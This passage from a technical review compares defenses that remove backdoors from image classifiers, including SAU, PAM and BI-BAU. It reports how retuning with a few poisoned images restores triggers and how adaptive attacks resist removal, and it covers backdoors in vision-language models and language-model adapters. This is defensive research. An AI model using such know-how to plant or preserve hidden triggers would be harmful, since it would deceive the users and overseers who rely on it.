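Wei and colleagues attribute the WaNet failure to the size of the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, WaNet changed the most affected pixel by 0.348 on average, which exceeds the search's limit of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded, the average was only 0.172. But the white BadNets patch also exceeds the limit on any pixel darker than 0.8, and SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. Blended mixes in its pattern at a strength of 20%, so it never changes a pixel value by more than 0.2. It therefore satisfies the assumption behind the bound, yet it left the highest ASR in the table. Halving the limit to 0.1 hardly changed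 the average ASR on CIFAR-10, which went from 2.51% to 2.55%. SAU evidently doesn't need to find the trigger itself, and a trigger's size alone doesn't determine whether SAU can remove the backdoor.

### Which part does the work

To separate the effects of the search and the update, Wei and colleagues replaced each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training, where the search is for any error the current model makes and the update trains the model toward the correct label. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over five runs.

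| Search | Update | BadNets: accuracy, ASR | Blended: accuracy, ASR | LF: accuracy, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 50.60, 0.27 | 51.47, 0.02 | 51.31, 0.72 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21, 0.30 | 38.35, 1.77 | 36.68, 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 53.05, 28.57 | 53.16, 69.22 | 52.57, 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66, 2.48 | 46.39, 38.03 | 46.69, 13.68 |

The search for shared examples removes the backdoor, since both rows that use it have an ASR below 2%. The shared update preserves accuracy. Requiring the correct label on heavily altered images lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points, probably because it forces the network to change far more than giving a different answer does. Letting the network choose another wrong class is therefore also why SAU keeps most of its accuracy.

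The method lost accuracy when clean data was scarce. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, reducing the clean set from 2,500 images to 500 lowered accuracy from 90.24% to 83.04%, and reducing it to 50 lowered accuracy to 67.86%. The ASR stayed below 2.2% throughout. Accuracy also varied between runs. Two of the paper's tables report what appears to be the same LF experiment, one with 90.32% accuracy and the other with 87.19%.

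### Unstable accuracy in the 2025 comparison

Peng and colleagues tested SAU on more attacks and at lower poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, it brought the ASR below 15% in 32 of 36 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, and all four exceptions were at 1% poisoning. The table gives examples of models that kept a high ASR or lost a lot of accuracy, with values in percent.

| Dataset, attack and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
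|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 1% | 93.14 → 65.38 | 74.73 → 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 1% | 93.76 → 90.02 | 94.88 → 36.16 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG, 1% | 93.82 → 91.07 | 83.40 → 33.71 |
| GTSRB, BadNets, 1% | 98.39 → 10.30 | 79.23 → 0.00 |
| GTSRB, SSBA, 5% | 98.01 → 6.32 | 99.22 → 0.00 |
| ImageNet100, LF, 1% | 83.92 → 67.38 | 99.56 → 2.93 |
| ImageNet100, Input-aware, 1% | 77.66 → 70.86 | 65.13 → 24.63 |

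An ASR of zero means little for the two GTSRB models, because they had lost nearly all their ability to recognize signs. A defender would notice this on clean images and could run the method again. The Blended failure on CIFAR-10, where the trigger still worked on more than a third of images, is harder to catch because clean accuracy stayed at 90.02%, similar to SAU's successful runs.

The large accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB were sporadic. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy after SAU was 90.74% at 10% poisoning and 89.32% at 5%, but only 65.38% at 1%. On ImageNet100, accuracy fell more consistently. The 15 backdoored models that started above 83% lost 10.8 points on average, about twice as much as with two-stage symmetry connectivity. Even a model with no backdoor fell from 84.32% to 76.93%.

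SAU was also poorly suited to encoders trained without class labels. When Peng and colleagues applied it to such an encoder together with a classifier for STL10, accuracy fell from 76.74% to 21.52%.

They attribute the drops to aggressive unlearning and to the lack of a guarantee that the unlearning loss converges, but they tested neither explanation. Most neural network training lacks such a guarantee, so its absence alone can't explain why SAU was less stable than other methods. I-BAU, which also trains on altered images, fell to 6.12% accuracy on the same GTSRB model with SSBA, so the cause may be something the two methods have in common.

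Peng and colleagues also set λ to 0.1, ten times the value Wei and colleagues used in the original work. As the stop sign example shows, a larger λ gives more weight to finding changes that cause errors, which could make the training images harder and reduce accuracy. The larger λ can't be the whole explanation either, since the same value worked well on most CIFAR-10 models. Repeated runs at both values would show how much of the instability comes from λ.

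### No term for the weights

SAU's objective depends on the backdoored weights only through the backdoored model's outputs, and it contains no distance, direction or path in weight space. Path-aware minimization, by contrast, uses the backdoored weights themselves to determine where to compute each gradient.

One clear advantage of relying on outputs is that SAU's loss would stay exactly as high if the backdoored network's neurons were reordered.

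The disadvantage is that the same outputs can come from weights with very different margins. Suppose that on a triggered image in the toy model, the true class scores 4, the attacker's class scores 10 and a third class scores 2. SAU could raise the third score to 12 and leave the other two unchanged. The attacker's class would then have a probability of about 12%, the unlearning loss would be only 0.13, and the ASR would be zero. On the line back to the backdoored model, the third score is 2 + 10t, which is below the attacker's score of 10 when t is less than 0.8. The backdoor would therefore be inactive only on the fifth of the line nearest the purified model.

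SAU need not reach such a solution. It trains for 100 passes over the clean set on CIFAR-10, and the unlearning loss keeps changing the model after its prediction has changed, so SAU may move the model well away from the backdoor. Only measurements on real networks can show which happens.

The main studies of these paths leave the question open. Wei and colleagues do not report interpolating between the backdoored and purified weights. Min and colleagues interpolated between such weights for other purification methods, but not for SAU. Peng and colleagues plot the loss around several curves, but none of these leads to a model purified with SAU. Zhu and colleagues found a relatively low backdoor existence coefficient for SAU, which suggests a substantial change inside the network, but the coefficient compares activations, not positions in weight space. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning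 through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* includes SAU in its retuning tests but doesn't trace the path.

Measuring SAU's linear path would require plotting accuracy on triggered images as well as the usual backdoor error. Backdoor error counts any prediction other than the attacker's target class as a success for the defender, even if that prediction is wrong. Accuracy on triggered images would show whether the networks along the path ignore the trigger or still react to it in another way.

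## The 2026 retest of purified models and a rival explanation

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the results of retuning models purified with shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), path-aware minimization (PAM) and several other methods, a direct test of whether their backdoors are gone. After retuning, the trigger worked on 78% of images for SAU and 45% for PAM, averaged over ten attacks. The paper also introduces a defense, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), based on a theory of forgetting rather than on paths between networks.

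### Ten attacks on ResNet-18

BI-BAU's developers planted the backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then retuned each purified network with one, two or five poisoned images, depending on the attack. Two of the ten attacks are adaptive versions of Blended and of a patch trigger. In both, the attacker leaves the correct label on some triggered images and trains with a weaker trigger than the one used later, which makes the network's internal representations of triggered and ordinary images harder to tell apart.

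The table gives averages in percent. The last column is for the query-based attack, which leaves the purified weights unchanged. BI-BAU has versions for known and unknown target classes. Its figures here are for the unknown case, which is the realistic one.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | ASR with weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
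| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| True trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |

SAU shows the largest gap between the usual measure and the retuning test. Of the four older defenses, it had the lowest ASR before retuning and the highest afterwards. BTI-DBF and ANP had left some backdoors working before retuning, so part of their final ASR comes from failed purification, not reactivation.

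PAM's average hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | PAM, before → after | BTI-DBF, after | BI-BAU, after | True trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA | 5.80 → 1.90 | 2.30 | 7.00 | 26.10 |
| Input-aware | 8.30 → 9.60 | 29.10 | 7.00 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 20.30 → 19.40 | 97.70 | 12.80 | 0.10 |
| Blended | 0.40 → 20.00 | 96.50 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive patch | 28.40 → 45.60 | 31.00 | 19.00 | 0.00 |
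| BadNets | 0.00 → 58.10 | 88.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| SIG | 4.04 → 69.62 | 92.86 | 33.77 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive Blended | 54.70 → 72.50 | 61.20 | 4.90 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 0.00 → 72.66 | 95.42 | 20.92 | 2.60 |
| Refool | 6.70 → 82.50 | 88.70 | 11.60 | 70.80 |

The BI-BAU paper attributes PAM's failures to its reliance on BTI-DBF for substitute images. Refool, SIG and Narcissus rely on features that clean images also use, so BTI-DBF can't cleanly separate the trigger's features from the rest. The table is broadly consistent with this, since PAM did badly on all three. Running PAM on real triggered images instead of substitutes would test this directly, but nobody has reported doing so.

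PAM also failed against Refool on other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR was still 89.90% before retuning, so PAM had barely affected the backdoor, and it was 82.00% afterward. On traffic signs (GTSRB, with VGG-19), PAM reduced the ASR to 0.01%, but retuning brought nearly all of it back, to 91.29%.

### Results that don't fit

Purification with the true trigger is meant to show what perfect information can achieve, yet on CIFAR-10 its Refool model went from 2.60% to 70.80%. Better substitute images might therefore not have been enough for PAM to resist Refool there. On the other two datasets, the true-trigger model resisted Refool, ending at 0.10% and 0.01%, but on Tiny-ImageNet it regained 42.30% on Blended.

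Perhaps two Refool images are enough to teach the trigger to any CIFAR-10 network. BI-BAU's 11.60% on the same images counts against this, though BI-BAU trains on altered images and may make a network slow to learn faint patterns in general. Retuning a network that never had a backdoor would settle the question. BI-BAU's developers state that clean models strongly resist retuning, but their results tables don't include one. The frozen-weights test gives only 4.30% for the true-trigger model on Refool, but this is weak evidence of removal because the search, in its original design, penalizes changes that fool that model.

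The two exceptions, Refool and SSBA, also make BI-BAU look closer to the true-trigger method than it is on the other attacks. Its developers describe the methods as close, with averages of 12.48% for BI-BAU and 10.04% for the true-trigger method. Without Refool and SSBA, the averages are 13.3% and 0.4%, and the true-trigger method is better on all eight remaining attacks.

The paper's text lists BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists well, but its table gives a figure of 58.10% for PAM on BadNets. The printed average includes that figure, so it isn't a mistake made after the averaging. PAM's BadNets models ended at 1.34% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.01% on traffic signs, which would fit the text much better.

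### The 2024 and 2026 measurements

Min and colleagues had found that PAM had a 3.90% ASR after retuning on BadNets at 5% poisoning. Their tests at 10% poisoning are a closer match to the 2026 study, which used that rate for BadNets, Blended and SSBA. The table compares the two studies' results in percent.

| Method | BadNets: 2024, 2026 | Blended: 2024, 2026 | SSBA: 2024, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
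| ANP | 100, 3.60 | 76.96, 27.50 | 91.92, 44.90 |
| BTI-DBF | 100, 88.60 | 83.43, 96.50 | 93.82, 2.30 |
| PAM | 1.47, 58.10 | 7.44, 20.00 | 2.63, 1.90 |
| True trigger | 1.58, 0.00 | 4.78, 0.00 | 3.70, 26.10 |

On BadNets, ANP and PAM have traded places. BTI-DBF on SSBA went from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

The protocols differ in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
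| Training of the backdoored network | 100 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Clean accuracy of the BadNets model | 93.73% | 90.00% |
| Poisoned images for BadNets, Blended, SSBA | 5, 1, 10 | 5, 1, 5 |
| Clean images added for retuning | enough to make 1,000 in total | "0.02%" of the training set |
| Runs per result | average of 3 | not stated |
| PAM's step size | chosen for each attack | not stated |

If the 0.02% figure is correct, it amounts to ten CIFAR-10 images, so five of the fifteen retuning images for BadNets would carry the trigger, compared with five in a thousand in 2024. The figure may be a misprint for 2% (a fraction of 0.02), which would match the earlier design that the 2026 study set out to follow. The number of updates would also differ. With batches of 128 images, five passes over 1,000 images give 40 updates, while five passes over 15 images give only five, each with a much larger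 share of poisoned images.

However, a change in the dose alone cannot explain the BadNets results. A stronger or weaker retuning attack should have moved the ASR for ANP and PAM in the same direction, but one rose and the other fell. Either the purified networks differed, or the measurements were very noisy.

ANP's results probably differ because it pruned more heavily in 2026. It lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy by 0.4 points in 2024 and by 3.8 points in 2026. Heavier pruning would remove more of the backdoor as well as more of the rest of the model. This doesn't explain the results for every attack, since ANP lowered the Input-aware model's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and that model's ASR still rose back to 51.60%.

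The trigger inversion that PAM shares with BTI-DBF may have run differently in 2026. Both methods lost more accuracy on BadNets than in 2024. PAM lost 4.2 points, up from 1.3, and BTI-DBF alone lost 3.4, up from 1.4. If the inversion produced poorer substitute images, they would have hurt PAM whatever its step size. A small step size is the more obvious explanation for PAM's result, since Min and colleagues had shown that small steps leave the backdoor easier to restore, but a small step usually preserves accuracy.

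There is also direct evidence of noise. The BI-BAU paper reports the ASR of BTI-DBF on Blended twice, with the same network and dataset and before any retuning, as 5.60% in the main comparison and 82.60% in the retuning comparison. If a method's results vary this much between runs, one run can't support fine distinctions. Some entries also look like copying errors. For traffic signs, one pruning method has the same four figures on BadNets as on the adaptive patch attack.

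Individual table entries in either study are therefore less reliable than patterns that hold across attacks and datasets. One such pattern is SAU's vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, where its average ASR after retuning was 77.73% and 85.51%, respectively. Another is PAM's weakness on Refool and SIG, two attacks that Min and colleagues did not test. The 2026 BadNets result is not a strong reason to reject the 2024 result, which is an average of three runs with a control.

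### Purification as forgetting

The theory behind BI-BAU comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often lose an earlier task while learning a later one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. BI-BAU aims to cause this forgetting, which is usually unwanted. The theory treats a purified model's history as a sequence of three tasks, in which the model learns the clean task, then the backdoor, then unlearning.

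In a real attack, the network learns the clean task and the backdoor together. To defend treating them as sequential, the developers trained ResNet-18 on BadNets images in three ways: both tasks at once, the backdoor first, and the clean task first. All three networks ended with similar accuracy and ASR. Order doesn't seem to matter for BadNets, but the developers didn't repeat the experiment with Refool or SIG, where the two tasks overlap most and the assumption is most doubtful.

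By their definition, unlearning is complete when the purified network gives the same outputs as a network that learned only the clean task, on both clean and triggered images.

This definition is much stricter than requiring a low ASR. In the toy model, a network without a backdoor has an attacker's score of b = 0. The shallow purified network at b = 3.5 fails the definition even though its ASR is zero, and so does an over-corrected network at b = −40. A network that classifies triggered images as some third class, which SAU allows, also fails.

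### The condition on the weights

To turn the definition into a condition on training, the developers assume that the network is linearized. This means that its output on an image x changes in proportion to the weights, with a gradient g(x) that stays fixed throughout training. Let w_c be the weights after the clean task, w₀ the backdoored weights and w₁ the purified ones. The difference between the purified and the clean network's outputs is then

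f₁(x) − f_c(x) = g(x) · [(w₁ − w₀) + (w₀ − w_c)]

Complete unlearning requires this to be zero on both kinds of image:

1. On clean images, the developers assume that planting the backdoor changed nothing, so g(x) · (w₀ − w_c) = 0. Purification must therefore leave the clean outputs alone as well, which gives g(x) · (w₁ − w₀) = 0.
2. On triggered images, the two terms must cancel. They cancel if w₁ − w₀ = −(w₀ − w_c), so that purification exactly reverses the weight change that planted the backdoor.

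The developers derive from this that the gradients on the images used in unlearning should be parallel to the backdoor's weight change, w₀ − w_c, and perpendicular to the clean task's weight change. Training on these images can then undo the backdoor without disturbing the clean task.

They call the condition necessary, but the second step shows only that reversal is sufficient. Suppose the backdoor changed two weights by (10, 0), where the first weight affects the model's response to the trigger and the second affects its output on neither clean nor triggered images. Changing the weights by (−10, 100) during purification would then remove the backdoor completely, even though this change is 84° away from an exact reversal. Purification only has to reverse the part of the backdoor's change that affects the model's output on triggered images.

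With that correction, the condition makes the path explanation more precise. Min and colleagues describe a robust model as one that has moved far enough from w₀ along the path, which leaves open which movements count and when to stop. The forgetting account sets the clean network's behavior as the target, so movement that doesn't affect the model's response to the trigger doesn't count, and movement past the target introduces a new error.

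The two accounts also explain PAM's failure on Refool differently. In the path explanation, PAM stopped too near the backdoored model. In the forgetting account, its substitute images pushed the weights in the wrong direction, so pushing them further might not have helped. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by training a network on the clean task first and adding the backdoor afterwards. They would then know w_c and could measure how much of a purified model's change in weights reverses the backdoor. BI-BAU's developers trained such a network but do not report this measurement or any interpolation between backdoored and purified weights.

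### What the linearized network leaves out

In a linearized network, a training step changes the output on each image by an amount that depends only on the current outputs and on fixed similarities between images. Two such networks with the same outputs on the relevant images therefore respond identically to retuning. If unlearning were complete, the backdoor would return no faster than a clean network learns it.

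Real networks also change their internal features, and this breaks the guarantee. Suppose that an early layer detects the trigger with strength u, the last layer passes the signal on with weight v, and the attacker's score is b = u · v. Consider three networks:

| Network | u | v | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Purified in the last layer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Never backdoored | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

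The purified network and the one that never had a backdoor have the same outputs, so the purified network meets the definition. But the gradient for v is proportional to u, and the rise in b after the first retuning step is proportional to u². That rise is therefore 2,500 times as large in the purified network as in the other.

A leftover trigger detector of this sort is one of the main possible explanations for why a few poisoned images restore a backdoor. The linearized theory can't represent such a detector because it treats the network's features as fixed. The theory describes only networks whose scores reveal the backdoor, such as the one at b = 3.5, not those whose outputs are already clean.

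### How BI-BAU works

The theory requires training images that a clean network would classify correctly but the backdoored network assigns to the attacker's class. The defender has no clean network, so BI-BAU substitutes the model it is purifying and alternates between making images and updating that model.

The inner step starts from a clean image and changes each pixel by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, over 20 small steps. It looks for a change that does three things at once:

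- It makes the backdoored model give the attacker's class or, if the defender doesn't know that class, any wrong answer.
- It keeps the current model's answer correct and close to the backdoored model's answer on the unaltered image.
- It shifts the image's internal features toward whatever the backdoored model's last layer responds to more strongly than the current one's.

SAU searches for images that both models misclassify in the same way, while BI-BAU searches for images that the models classify differently. At the start the models are identical, so no image can meet the first two aims together and the search has to compromise between them.

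A setting k controls the angle between the feature shift and the image's own clean features. The term that contains k is highest when this angle is 180° − 90° · k. The shift is at right angles to the clean features when k = 1, which protects them, and points in the opposite direction when k = 0. The developers used k = 0.8 (108°) for most attacks, 0.4 (144°) for Refool, and 0.2 (162°) for SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks.

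In the outer step, BI-BAU trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels and on clean images. It adds two terms that depend on the weights:

clean penalty = (w₀ − w)ᵀ F_clean (w₀ − w)

backdoor penalty = 1 / [1 + (w₀ − w)ᵀ F_altered (w₀ − w)]

Each F is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on a set of images depend on each weight. The first penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for predictions on clean images. The second falls as the model moves away from w₀ in the weights that matter for the altered images.

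BI-BAU includes the main idea of the path explanation, since it rewards movement away from the backdoored weights. Unlike distance-driven detoxification, it does not reward movement that has no effect. If only b matters for the altered images, with an importance of 1, lowering b by 10 reduces the backdoor penalty from 1 to about 0.01, while moving 100 units in an irrelevant direction leaves it at 1.

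The developers tested the parts on four attacks. The "clean" terms are the search's second aim and the clean penalty, and the "backdoor" terms are its third aim and the backdoor penalty. All figures are average percentages.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
| With the clean terms | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
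| With the backdoor terms | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

The backdoor terms provide nearly all the protection against retuning, and the clean terms recover some accuracy. However, the developers added the two backdoor terms at the same time. One shapes the images and the other moves the weights, so the test doesn't show which of them makes the model resistant, and it doesn't settle the question of paths.

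### Accuracy costs and failures

On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU reduced average clean accuracy by 4.3 points in the main comparison and by 6.1 points in the retuning comparison. The drop in the main comparison was largest for SIG (10.5 points) and Narcissus (8.9). The forgetting account predicts this, because removing a backdoor that shares features with the clean task should also reduce clean accuracy. But the developers used different settings for these attacks, including a learning rate five times as high, and those settings alone could have lowered accuracy.

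The settings are also hard to choose in practice, because a defender who doesn't know which attack produced the backdoor can't know whether to set k to 0.8 or 0.2.

BI-BAU did worst against SIG, whose ASR after retuning was 33.77% on CIFAR-10 and 96.72% on Tiny-ImageNet. Narcissus's ASR also returned to 66.68% on Tiny-ImageNet. The developers nevertheless write that BI-BAU consistently keeps a low ASR under retuning on these additional datasets.

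They also purified a vision transformer initialized from CLIP's image encoder. Retuning raised its ASR on BadNets from 3.30% to 54.98%. The version of BI-BAU that knows the attacker's class ended at 0.76% on the same attack but at 47.70% on Input-aware, where the other version reached 10.38%. The Blended model's clean accuracy fell from 95.32% to 73.03%. The test included no other defense, so it's unclear whether transformers are harder to purify in general or only with BI-BAU.

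Finally, the developers tested their own method against stronger versions of the two adaptive attacks, trained so that triggered images had nearly the same internal features as ordinary images of the attacker's class. BI-BAU kept the average ASR after retuning at 7.70%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to about 75%. An attacker who can't save the backdoor can therefore still make removing it reduce the model's accuracy. The developers concede that coupling the two sets of features even more closely might get past the defense.

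### Activations that look clean

BI-BAU's developers also measured the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares activations in the purified, backdoored and clean networks. They used only the last ten convolutional layers and passed the result through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1:

reported value = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 · (coefficient − 0.5)))

On this scale, the backdoored network scores 0.88 and the clean network 0.12. The developers treat values closer to zero as better removal, but their own definition of complete unlearning makes 0.12 the target. BI-BAU's value of 0.014 on the Input-aware attack corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.56, so that network resembles the backdoored one much less than a clean network does.

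The table averages the reported values over the seven attacks that the developers measured, next to the ASR after retuning for the same seven.

| Defense | Average reported value | Average ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.6% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.2% |
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.1% |

SAU and BI-BAU look equally clean by this measure, yet retuning restores the backdoor in SAU and mostly fails to in BI-BAU. On BadNets, the model that looked cleaner was the one that regained its backdoor. SAU had a value of 0.17 and an ASR after retuning of 96.90%, while ANP had 0.62 and 3.60%. The developers present the activations as strong support for complete removal, but the measure can't support that claim when SAU gets the same score. They report no values for PAM or for purification with the true trigger, which would have shown how a resistant model scores when it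 shares the others' starting point.

### Retuning tests for other 2026 defenses

The retuning test has not become standard. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues first identify the attacker's target class, then train the model on clean images to keep that class's score well below the highest competing score. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 96.80% to 0.53%. They claim that the method prevents reactivation in later training, but the later training in their main experiments is the method's own fine-tuning on clean images. They report no retuning with poisoned images in those experiments, which therefore don't show whether such retuning would restore the backdoor.

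Two studies of other kinds of model examine which directions in the weights carry a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning in models that answer questions about images. Most of the main directions agreed to within 30°, but a few in the poisoned update were more than 70° away from anything in the clean one. Removing those few reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about zero before any retuning. The four existing defenses tested left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions in place.

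Their method nearly meets the condition from continual learning, because it reverses the part of the weight change that belongs to the backdoor and keeps the rest. It also doesn't require the clean network that the defender lacks. The defender can instead start from the public weights from before fine-tuning and take a few training steps on clean images to find the direction of a harmless update. The owner of a classifier that an attacker trained from scratch has no such starting weights.

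Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested backdoors in adapters, small sets of added weights that customize a language model. They retuned on five poisoned examples and included a clean base model as a control, which the BI-BAU tables lack. After one pass, ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for most existing weight-editing defenses and still 0% for the clean model. After two passes, the clean model also reached 100%, so a two-pass test without this control would have made the high ASR look like a failure of purification.

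An adapter trained on harmless data was more resistant than the base model, with an ASR of 41.7% after two passes. Fu and Gao then rotated its weights at random, which changed their direction but not the size of the update, and the ASR rose to 100%. The resistance therefore came from the direction of the weights, not their distance from the base model. The adapter was also more resistant than a model that never had a backdoor, so a defense could do better than matching a clean model, the standard for complete unlearning.
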